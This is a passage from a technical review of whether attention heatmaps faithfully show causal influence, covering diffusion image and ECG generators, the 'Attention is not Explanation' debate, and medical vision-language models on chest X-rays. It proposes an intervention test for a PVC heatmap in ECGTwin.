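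These results don't contradict those of Hertz and colleagues. If inserting the dog's map stops the dog from becoming a rabbit, the map strongly affects the image. But it affects what the object is as well as where it is, and the map for one word can depend on the words around it. Reading the heatmap for "effusion" as a record of where that one word acted overlooks both findings.

### Which token, head and step

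Causal tests have also exposed problems with choosing which map to display. *Follow the Flow* (2025) describes a test that encodes the full prompt, replaces all but a few of the token vectors with padding, and generates an image from what remains. When "pelican" was split into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an", only "lic" produced a pelican. An average over all three tokens would mix one informative map with two that have little to do with the bird. The same could happen with "cardiomegaly", which the X-ray model of Dombrowski and colleagues split into four tokens. ECGTwin avoids this by giving each statement one vector.

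Attention heads also differ from one another. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces how a model places one object relative to another to a circuit with two key cross-attention heads. If only a few heads control the output, a heatmap averaged over all heads can hide their contribution. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that selecting heads sharpened their maps of animals, though they measured overlap rather than the heads' effect.

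The timing of a token's influence also matters. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) describes changing the prompt partway through a generation and checking whether the new concept appears. In the examples, the concept's maps tended to be clear and focused when the prompt changed at steps where insertion usually succeeded, and weak or scattered when it changed at less successful steps. All the maps for a concept share one colour scale, so the difference isn't an artefact of rescaling each map separately. This is modest evidence in favour of the maps, since their quality followed the success of the intervention, but it rests on visual inspection of selected cases.

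Sound, like an ECG, is a signal over time, so a test on an audio model is closer to the ECG case. Chen, Yu and He (2026), in *Inside the Latent Flow*, studied SAM Audio, a model that isolates a sound the user describes. Text enters the model through cross-attention and through a vector that adjusts the signal in the same way at every moment. In 2,500 paired runs on speech, they disabled each route in turn and, in a separate condition, made all the cross-attention weights equal.

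| Change to the model | Separation quality (dB) | Intelligibility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cross-attention weights | −4.44 | −0.101 |
| No cross-attention | −7.99 | −0.206 |
| No global text vector | −14.13 | −0.219 |

Equal weights would make every heatmap one solid colour, yet they reduced intelligibility only about half as much as removing cross-attention altogether. So much of cross-attention's contribution did not depend on the pattern a heatmap shows. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the global vector controls which sound the model extracts. Their separation scores support this better than their intelligibility scores, where the two routes are nearly equal. SE-Diff is the ECG generator that, like SAM Audio, has both kinds of text route. In ECGTwin the statements have no global route, so equal weights might do more damage there.

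### Generators with joint attention

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, no longer have separate cross-attention layers. They put the text tokens and image positions into one sequence, where every element can attend to every other. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) divides the resulting table of weights into four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. Because information flows in both directions, the vector for a word takes in information from the image as it passes through the layers. In the later layers, the map for "effusion" therefore reflects a mixture of the word and the image.

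*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) gets sharper heatmaps from such models by adding extra tokens for concepts such as "cat" or "sky". These tokens take information from the image and from one another without affecting the image or the prompt. The heatmap shows how similar the attention layer's output at each image position is to its output for the concept. On 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, these heatmaps reached an mIoU of 71.0, against 59.9 for Flux's raw cross-attention weights.

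This clearly improves localisation, but the concept tokens are designed not to influence the image. A good ConceptAttention map shows where the network represents a cat, but it cannot show that the word "cat" in the prompt put it there. Helbling and colleagues tested their maps only against outlines.

Other work on joint attention has directly tested how attention weights affect the output, and the results should worry anyone who reads a high weight as a sign of importance. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied tokens that attract an outsized share of attention. In Stable Diffusion 3, they forced the weight of the most-attended token for each head at each step to almost zero, keeping the prompt and the noise fixed. Over 553 prompts, doing this in a middle layer changed the score for agreement between text and image by −0.0005, well within the 0.002 they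 had set as negligible. But the pictures changed about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random tokens.

The most-attended tokens therefore affected the image but were not necessary for it to match the prompt. But the agreement score is coarse. A similar score for ECGs might barely change if a PVC moved from one beat to another, so a test of the PVC map has to measure the beats themselves.

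Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found an even less direct route in Qwen-Image. Its text encoder is a language model that wraps each prompt in formatting markers, such as the one that closes the user's turn. With short prompts, five of these markers received 76% of the image-to-text attention. With prompts averaging 82 tokens, their share fell to 29%, but each marker still received about seven times as much attention as each prompt token.

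The markers contain almost nothing about the prompt when they enter the generator. Replacing them with an average from 100 other prompts usually left the picture nearly unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first layer and passes from the image to the markers in the second, and that later layers use the markers. They also removed a quarter of the attention heads during the late denoising steps, choosing those that attended most to the prompt's words, and accuracy on a test of whether the requested objects appear fell by only 1.4 points. A heatmap for "apple" built from those heads would show weights that had little effect at that stage.

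Some bright areas may be unrelated to the text. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models of this kind also concentrate attention at the corners of the image.

ECGTwin uses ordinary cross-attention and has no formatting markers, so these results don't transfer to it directly. But they do mean that a heatmap method validated on Stable Diffusion needs new causal tests before anyone applies it to a medical generator with joint attention.

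### A test for the PVC map

The same kind of intervention could settle whether ECGTwin's PVC heatmap reflects a causal effect. The test needs the version without an autoencoder, so that each weight corresponds to a moment in the recording. It also needs a request with at least two statements, such as "Sinus rhythm" and "PVC", because blocking the only statement would leave the softmax with nothing to weight.

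The researcher first generates a recording and marks the beats where the PVC statement has its highest weight. The second run reuses the same starting noise and the same random noise that the sampler adds at each step. In every layer and head and at every step, the researcher subtracts a very large number from the PVC statement's score at the marked beats, which reduces its weight there to zero. In a third run, the researcher does the same at an equal number of randomly chosen beats, over windows of the same length. In a fourth, the researcher blocks the statement everywhere to confirm that the PVC depends on it.

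Blocking one statement raises the weights of the others. If "PVC" had a weight of 0.73 at the abnormal beat and "Sinus rhythm" had 0.27, blocking "PVC" raises the weight of "Sinus rhythm" to 1, and that increase alone might turn the beat normal. The researcher should therefore repeat the runs with the weights unchanged and the PVC statement's value vector set to zero at the chosen beats. Wu and Summa also intervened on both scores and values.

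The outcome is the change in each QRS complex: its width, its shape and how early it comes. Software can measure these, and a cardiologist who doesn't know which run produced a recording can label the beats.

| Result | Consequence for the map |
|---|---|
| Blocking the marked beats makes them narrow and regular; blocking random beats leaves the PVCs intact | Supports the map: the statement acts where the weight is high |
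| Both blocks remove the PVCs about equally often | Defeats it: the location of the weight makes no difference |
| Only blocking the statement everywhere removes the PVCs | Defeats it: the statement can produce them from other positions |
| Blocking the marked beats moves the PVCs to other beats | Supports a local effect, but the map doesn't explain the choice of beat |
| Blocking works before step 500 but not from step 100 onwards | Defeats the published map, which comes from step 100, as a record of the cause |

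The last row requires extra runs that block the statement during only part of the process.

One recording would prove little, but testing many takes little computing time. Lai and colleagues report that the standard ECGTwin runs about 140 steps per second on one graphics card while generating ten recordings at once, so ten recordings take about seven seconds. For 200 patients with 12 beats each, blocking each beat in turn and adding one unblocked and one fully blocked run per patient makes 2,800 recordings, which would take a little over half an hour. Even if the version without an autoencoder took 64 times as long, the job would finish in about a day and a half. The researcher could then check, within each recording, whether the beats with the highest weights change most when blocked.

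A reverse test would be stricter. The software would shift the saved attention weights for all the statements by one beat and insert them into a new run that starts from the same noise. If the PVC moved with the weights in most patients, the weights would be helping to place it. If the PVC stayed where it was, the heatmap would be following a beat that other parts of the network had placed.

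## Why attention weights can mislead: text classifiers and medical transformers

Three years before prompt-to-prompt editing, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the same kind of intervention on text classifiers and mostly got the opposite result. In *Attention is not Explanation*, they found that they could often replace a classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get the same answer. Papers on medical heatmaps still cite the dispute that followed.

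### Shuffled weights and unchanged answers

In these classifiers, a recurrent network runs through the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer gives each word a weight, and an output layer computes the answer from the weighted average of the vectors. Colouring each word by its weight gives a heatmap of the text.

Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven yes-or-no tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. They also trained them to answer questions about news articles and short artificial stories, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, high weights should fall on the words that matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the answer.

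To check the first expectation, they computed two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the tasks, attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace concede that neither measure is the ground truth.

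To test the second expectation, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. In many cases the model's output barely changed, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review the same score, 0.01, with both.

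Discharge summaries that indicated diabetes were an exception, because changing the weights changed the model's answer. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries nearly determine the diagnosis, so a model that gives them no weight loses its evidence.

### How the arithmetic allows it

An attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and different weights can produce the same average. Suppose "fluid" and "effusion" have the same value vector, (4, 2), and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The layer outputs (3.6, 1.8) + (0.4, 0.2) = (4, 2). Swapping the weights gives (0.4, 0.2) + (3.6, 1.8) = (4, 2). The heatmap now highlights "effusion" instead of "fluid", but nothing else in the model changes.

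When the answer is a single number, different attention weights can produce it even if the value vectors differ. Suppose three words contribute 2, 1 and 0 to a yes-or-no score before weighting. Putting all the weight on the second word gives a score of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, so many combinations of its 179 weights can produce the same score.

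Another problem is that layers before the attention layer mix information between positions, so the vector at each word already contains information from other words. Suppose that in the phrase "no effusion", the vector at "effusion" is half its own content and half content from "no", while the vector at "no" is 90% its own content. If the attention weights are 0.9 for "effusion" and 0.1 for "no", the share of the output that comes from "no" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The heatmap highlights "effusion", but more than half of the output comes from "no", which reverses the meaning.

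Jain and Wallace tested this explanation by replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. Agreement between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Attention weights are therefore a much better guide to a model's inputs when the network has not already mixed those inputs together, but modern networks rarely keep them separate.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other importance measures but rejected the argument from replaced weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

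They proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the classifier with equal weights on all words and see whether it got worse. On two news datasets it barely did. Its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) were 0.960 and 0.934 with equal weights, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 with learned weights. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 with equal weights.

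In another test, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little for short film-review sentences, but they varied so much for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable.

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that learned them. They built a simpler network that processes each word separately and gave it attention weights from different sources.

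| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial classifier | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the classifier's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the classifier's weights do contain information about which words matter. For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversarial classifier to give the same answers as the original while making its weights as different as possible. Its weights were poor guides to which words matter, except on the anaemia task.

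Adversarial classifiers do exist, however. On IMDb, one scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the ordinary model, and its attention weights diverged from the ordinary model's by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. The original claim is therefore right that two models can agree on nearly every answer and produce clearly different heatmaps, so neither heatmap can be the one faithful account of how to reach that answer. However, its claim that the weights are arbitrary does not hold. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether a user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

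How much attention weights can vary without changing a model's prediction also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train adversaries for question answering and sentence inference did not produce different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already noted that shuffling the weights affected question answering more than yes-or-no tasks. Alternative weights seem harder to find when outputs are richer, which is encouraging for models that generate whole images.

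### Attention maps in medical vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the model uses its final state to make the diagnosis. The usual attention map shows the class token's attention weights over the patches in the last layer. By then every patch vector can contain information from the whole image, so the "no effusion" problem applies to these maps too.

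In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) compared attention maps with two other explanation methods. GradCAM combines a layer's features with the gradient of the predicted class. The Chefer method traces relevance back from the prediction through all the layers, using both gradients and attention weights. The researchers trained the same transformer on each of four datasets, once from random parameters and once from each of three kinds of pretraining on ordinary photographs. For every dataset, medical experts drew boxes on 50 images that showed disease.

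One score was the share of images in which the brightest point fell inside the expert's box. The other was the intersection over union (IoU) between that box and the tightest box around the brightest 5% of pixels. The table gives results for the models that had learned to reconstruct masked photographs, which were the most accurate on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Hits, GradCAM | Hits, attention | Hits, Chefer | IoU, GradCAM | IoU, attention | IoU, Chefer |
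|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Breast tumours on MRI | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Bone X-rays | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Across the 16 combinations of dataset and starting point, attention had more hits than the Chefer method in 10 and fewer in 4, but the Chefer method had the higher IoU in 13. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the most important spot and the Chefer method for everything else.

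The individual rows give more reason for caution than the averages. On the polyp images, the model that started from random parameters was 96.0% accurate, and its attention map hit the box in 96% of cases. Supervised pretraining raised accuracy to 99.7% but lowered the hit rate to 36%. Either the better classifier used evidence outside the boxes or its attention map stopped reflecting the evidence it used, and overlap scores can't distinguish the two. On the inflamed-oesophagus images, the boxes are so large that the attention map of the weakest classifier, which was 69% accurate, hit them 98% of the time. Chung and colleagues warn that large boxes inflate scores and that agreement with experts can mislead when a model relies on spurious cues.

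Models for microscope slides of tissue use attention more simply. They cut a slide into as many as tens of thousands of patches, encode each one separately and average the resulting vectors, weighted by attention. Separate encoding avoids most of the mixing between patches. *GCE-MIL* (2026) criticizes developers for training the weights only to improve classification and then reusing them as evidence. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) cautions that a high weight need not mean causal importance, and recommends changing or removing the weights as a check.

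Attention rollout tries to account for mixing by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, much like the 0.54 calculation above, but it leaves out the value vectors and everything else the layers compute. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) describes a test on ordinary photographs that removes patches in order of their supposed importance and measures how the prediction changes. Rollout scored 0.27 on ImageNet, while three methods that use more than attention weights scored between 0.34 and 0.38.

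### PSF-Med: reworded questions and marked disease

Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measures how often these models give contradictory answers, called flips, when a user rewords the question. In one example, a model answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no when asked about radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung.

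Their benchmark paired 19,748 questions about chest X-rays with about 92,000 paraphrases. Across six medical models, the share of questions where paraphrasing flipped the answer at least once ranged from 8% to 58%. In a more strictly filtered version with 26,850 questions and nine models, it ranged from 3% to 37%.

They then took 200 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings, and extracted attention maps from MedGemma 4B, Google's open medical model. They averaged the weights over heads and over layers 10 to 20 and kept the highest tenth of the map. The highlighted area covered an average of 14.2% of the radiologist's box when the answer was stable and 8.4% when it flipped. The share of the highlighted area inside the box was 29.0% for stable answers and 10.6% for flips.

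Better overlap went with stabler answers, but both coverage figures are low. A map that highlighted a random tenth of the image would cover 10% of the box on average, so the maps for flipped answers did slightly worse than chance and those for stable answers slightly better. The link is also only a correlation. An enlarged heart has a bigger box than a small nodule and may be easier to recognise, which could produce both good overlap and stable answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the overlap an imperfect proxy and cite the 2019 dispute.

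Stable answers are weak evidence that a model is using the image. MedGemma 27B flipped its answer on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller 4B version. But with a blank image in place of the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer as before 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency evidently came from the wording of the question and from what it had learned about common diagnoses.

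A heatmap of the image could not show part of the cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature in layer 17 that responded to formal clinical phrasing. In 158 flips, undoing the change in that feature recovered an average of 45% of the lost margin between yes and no, and fully reversed 23 of the flips. Switching the feature off for all questions cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

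### Is it cross-attention?

The MedGemma maps that Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute to "cross-attention layers" are made of self-attention weights between text and image tokens in one sequence. Their appendix describes 256 image tokens placed in front of the text tokens. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) states that the model builds on Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single stack of self-attention layers that treats an image as a sequence of 256 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts this design with T5Gemma 2, which has a separate decoder with cross-attention to the encoded image and text.

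In MedGemma, each text token distributes its weight over places in the image and the other text it can attend to, whereas in a diffusion model each place distributes its weight over the words. A bright spot on a MedGemma map means that a text token gave that place more weight than other places, not that one word outweighed the others there. PSF-Med's overlap figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a diffusion model's maps would do on the same X-rays.

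Some chest X-ray models align text with images through cross-attention. *XBench* (2025) compared how well such models locate disease and found that three of them (DeViDe, KAD and CARZero) had the best combination of classification and localisation. The localisation scores again measure overlap.

### Hiding parts of the X-ray

Later in 2026, in *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested attention maps by altering the image instead of measuring overlap. They covered each of the 256 squares of an X-ray in grey, one at a time, and measured how much the margin between the model's answers changed. A faithful map should be brightest on the squares that change the margin most when covered.

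The rank correlation between attention and this effect was −0.098 for the original MedGemma 4B and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. On a second dataset MedGemma's correlation was +0.061, so attention and the effect seem almost unrelated. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, reached +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect for its map to match.

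They also repeated the overlap test on 637 PadChest cases and added control boxes, shifted or placed at random, which PSF-Med lacked. Coverage of the radiologist's box was 3.7%, lower than the 4.2% to 5.2% for the control boxes. A version of MedGemma that they had trained further to flip its answers less often had the most negative correlation of the three in their main comparison, −0.168. This is evidence against treating stable answers as a sign of trustworthy maps.

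Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers, used as positive controls, both passed the tests that the vision-language models failed. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, because one classifier's map placed 20.9% of its total inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best MedGemma attention map. The evidence from covering squares of the image is stronger, though this test can miss findings that a model recognises from several squares at once.

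A map that avoids the marked region could still be faithful if the model did not use that region. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by including a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region, and kept its answer when the editor altered the background. This left 3,940 cases across six models.

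Even on these cases, none of 11 existing methods reliably found the region. On the dataset with the largest boxes, raw attention maps had an IoU of 16%, attention rollout 3%, and a method that covers parts of the image 22%. Attention weighted by gradients reached 39% by marking almost the whole image. Xiong and colleagues reached 54% with their own method, which blanks out entire anatomical regions such as the heart and measures the effect on the answer.

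Attention can nevertheless affect what these models write. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) found practically no correlation (0.001) between how tightly clustered a general model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. But masking the 30% of patches with the highest weights lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports a more direct effect, which appeared when researchers gave a vision-language model strips of six pictures and forced 100 selected attention heads onto one picture. The model then answered about that picture 83% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Redirecting random heads didn't work, and redirecting all heads ruined the text. The MedGemma maps, which average over every head, therefore have the same weakness as averaged maps from image generators.

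### Which objections apply to a diffusion model

Swapping attention weights is more likely to change the output of a generator than that of a classifier. If the statements "Sinus rhythm" and "PVC" have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them changes an attention head's output by 0.8 times the difference between their value vectors, at every position where the swap happens. Later layers have to turn those outputs into a whole recording rather than a yes or a no. Prompt-to-prompt editing confirms that inserted weights can change a picture. But weights can still mislead when two tokens mean almost the same thing. If a user asks ECGTwin for "PVC" and "ventricular premature complex", the value vectors will probably be similar, so the split of weight between them could vary widely with little effect on the beat. Each statement's heatmap might then look faint even though the pair produced the abnormality.

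The equal-weights test transfers well to other models, and Chen and colleagues have already run it on an audio model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's version is harder to pass because they retrained the classifier, which gave it a chance to compensate. The closest equivalent for ECGTwin is the model variant without cross-attention for the reports, which followed the text nearly as well as the full model. In this respect, ECGTwin is worryingly similar to the news classifiers that hardly needed attention.

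Mixing fully affects the image side, where text information spreads between positions. On the text side, the amount of mixing depends on the encoder. The "no effusion" example could occur almost unchanged in Stable Diffusion, but ECGTwin avoids mixing between statements by encoding each one separately.

Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with leave-one-out scores needs adapting for a generator, which has no single prediction to compare before and after an input is removed. The nearest equivalent is the test proposed for the PVC map, which blocks the statement from one beat at a time.

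When researchers run a diffusion model on a real X-ray to locate a phrase, the equivalent of answering without using the X-ray is producing a map that follows the anatomy whatever the phrase. This failure has no direct counterpart when a generator starts from noise, because there is no input image. Rewording the phrase, as in PSF-Med, could test for it. "Left pleural effusion" and "fluid around the left lung" should give nearly the same map, and "right pleural effusion" should give a different one.

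## Better chest X-rays, worse maps: trained and frozen text encoders

Stable Diffusion was trained on photographs, so it needs further training to generate chest X-rays. Developers can train the text encoder together with the U-Net, or freeze the encoder and train only the U-Net. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the two options in a paper published online in 2023 and in conference proceedings in 2024. Training the encoder gave more realistic X-rays, but the heatmap for a disease's name then mostly missed the disease. They call this a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The loss of localisation is well documented, but the evidence for their explanation of it is much weaker.

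### Two versions of one model

Both versions started from Stable Diffusion v2 and learned from 162,651 chest X-rays, each paired with the radiologist's written impression. The version with the trained encoder followed the recipe of *RoentGen* (2022), an early chest X-ray generator built on Stable Diffusion, and ran for 60,000 training steps. The frozen version did best after 30,000 steps and needed less than half the computing time. Dombrowski and colleagues trained each version three times and averaged the results.

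They scored the maps on MS-CXR, which they had kept out of the training data. For each finding they chose a few keywords, such as "cardiomegaly" and "cardiac" for an enlarged heart. If a phrase had no keyword, they used every token except the start, end and padding tokens. They averaged the maps over all 16 cross-attention layers and all denoising steps.

They did not tune the keywords to raise the scores. In the frozen model, the map for "enlarged" reached a CNR of 1.16 on enlarged hearts, compared with 0.67 for their standard method. They noticed this but still left the word off their list, which makes the comparison more credible.

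### Where the maps fell

| Finding | AUC-ROC (%), trained | AUC-ROC (%), frozen | Top-1 (%), trained | Top-1 (%), frozen | CNR, trained | CNR, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 45 | 86 | 2 | 80 | −0.15 | 1.25 |
| Cardiomegaly | 45 | 73 | 2 | 40 | −0.16 | 0.67 |
| Consolidation | 53 | 86 | 14 | 48 | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Oedema | 54 | 89 | 29 | 70 | 0.09 | 1.36 |
| Lung opacity | 53 | 83 | 7 | 38 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
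| Pleural effusion | 40 | 83 | 3 | 66 | −0.27 | 1.05 |
| Pneumonia | 49 | 85 | 3 | 59 | −0.05 | 1.16 |
| Pneumothorax | 81 | 74 | 27 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Average | 54 | 79 | 10 | 45 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

With the text encoder trained, the maps were close to chance for most findings and often highlighted the ribs or the spine. Stable Diffusion's maps before any training on X-rays had an average AUC-ROC of 61% and a CNR of 0.32, which was better on both measures.

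Dombrowski and colleagues suspected that the varied wording of real reports made it too hard to learn text and images together, so they trained both versions on simpler text and scored them on phrases that name the finding. With only the disease name as text, the trained encoder's CNR rose from 0.15 to just 0.29, while the frozen one scored 0.80. Complicated reports therefore can't be the main cause. They also tried to repair the model by freezing the damaged encoder and training the U-Net for another 10,000 steps, but the AUC-ROC stayed at 52%.

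### More realistic by one measure

The usual score for realism is the FID, the distance measure that Lai and colleagues used for ECGs. For images, a network trained on photographs turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages and spread of those numbers between real and generated images. If each list had only one number, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the real images, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated images, the FID would be (5 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 8. It would be 0 if the averages and spreads were identical.

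The trained encoder's images had an FID of 61.9 and the frozen encoder's 75.5. A second FID, based on a network trained on chest X-rays, was also lower for the trained encoder, at 7.7 against 10.1. But FID is computed without the prompts, so it would not change if every generated X-ray were paired with another one's description. A model can therefore improve its FID without following its prompts any better.

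For that reason, Dombrowski and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could tell X-rays generated to show a disease from those generated to look healthy. Its AUC-ROC averaged 77.3% on the trained encoder's images and 77.1% on the frozen encoder's, compared with 84.6% on real X-rays. The frozen encoder did slightly better on six of the eight findings. So the better FID didn't make disease easier for the classifier to detect.

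A later benchmark gives further reason not to rely on the FID. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained on photographs are poorly suited to X-rays, and that the X-ray network behind the second FID is outdated. They computed the FID with a newer X-ray network and also tested whether adding generated images to the training data improves a disease classifier. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of about 125 and the best generator about 54, but adding images from either one raised the classifier's average AUC-ROC from 0.73 to 0.76.

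Dombrowski and colleagues' results on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, suggest that developers need not always choose between good images and good maps. After 150,000 steps, the frozen version had the better FID, 19.4 against 25.0, and slightly better maps, with an AUC-ROC of 91.5% against 90.1%. The trained encoder's maps dropped to 79.0% after 10,000 steps and then recovered. The encoder already had tokens for everyday words, whereas "cardiomegaly" is split into four tokens, so the trade-off may come from adapting a model to an unfamiliar field.

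In the second experiment, they trained a version with a frozen text encoder only on X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front, the usual view of a standing patient. Its FID was 48.0, better than that of the version with the trained encoder, and its maps still reached an AUC-ROC of 76.9%. Generating a single view is easier, so the two FID scores aren't directly comparable, but the result does show that a frozen encoder doesn't always lead to poor images.

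### The marker at the end of the phrase

To find out what had gone wrong, Dombrowski and colleagues scored the map of every common word in the test phrases. In the trained model, the words whose maps scored best were seldom related to the disease. The one token that stood out was the end-of-text marker, which they had excluded from the main test.

For consolidation, the marker's map had a CNR of 0.99, while the next best word, "patchy", had 0.11. For pneumonia, the marker scored 0.89 and no common word scored above zero. The marker scored lower for enlarged hearts, at 0.37. Overall, it scored 0.68 in the trained model and 0.72 in the frozen one, a much smaller difference than for the disease words, which scored 0.13 and 0.92.

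The end marker can carry location information because its vector draws on the whole phrase. On atelectasis, training the encoder shifted this information from the word to the marker. The CNR of the word "atelectasis" fell from 0.25 to −0.23, while the marker's rose from 0.37 to 0.80. A likely reason is that the training objective only rewards accurate noise estimates. Nothing in it ties a word to a region, so the U-Net can take the location from whichever token supplies it.

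Experiments on photograph generators show that the end marker can control the picture. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end markers of 1,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Given the words "a blue bird" with the marker from "a brown chair", the model tended to draw the object from the marker's prompt, though some information from the words survived. In *Padding Tone* (2025), blocking every token except the end marker in Stable Diffusion 2 lowered the score for agreement between image and prompt only from 0.33 to 0.31.

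Dombrowski and colleagues did not run such a test on their X-ray models. The CNR of 0.68 shows that the marker's weights overlap the disease, and the photograph experiments make it plausible that the marker also determines where the disease appears. Someone who looked only at the map for "atelectasis" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect the phrase with any part of the lung. A bad map for one token is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Realistic images don't show that a model's maps are reliable either, because the model with the better images had the worse maps for the words a doctor would look up.

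The marker's map can't replace the missing maps because it combines all of a report's findings. If a report mentions an enlarged heart and fluid at the base of the left lung, a reader can't tell which bright area belongs to which finding.

Yi and colleagues also found that the start marker received more than 90% of the attention weight on average, although its vector contains nothing about the prompt. The words, the end marker and the padding share the rest, so a heatmap for a disease name magnifies differences between small weights. The start marker's map can be roughly the inverse of the other tokens' maps, because the weight they gain over the diseased area comes largely from the start marker. In the frozen X-ray model, the start marker's CNR on atelectasis was −0.85, while the end marker's was 0.85.

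### The pneumothorax exception

Pneumothorax is the one finding where the trained encoder's maps did better, with a CNR of 0.97 against 0.68 for the frozen encoder. The classifier also recognised pneumothorax more easily in the trained encoder's images, at 79.6% against 70.1%.

The maps were unstable, however. Their brightest pixel fell inside the box in 27% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points across the three trainings. Before training on any X-rays, Stable Diffusion reached an AUC-ROC of 71% on pneumothorax, close to the frozen version's 74%. Its highest CNR for a single word was 0.73, for "small". A model without medical training can't have learned what a small pneumothorax looks like, so its maps probably highlight parts of the image where these air pockets often lie. Many of the test phrases place them at the top of the lung.

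Pneumothorax, the exception, also inflates the trained encoder's average CNR. The paper's averages match a weighting by number of cases, and pneumothorax accounts for 245 of the 1,162 cases. Without it, the trained encoder's average falls from 0.13 to about −0.09, so its maps were on average slightly brighter outside the box than inside.

### What "interpretability" covers here

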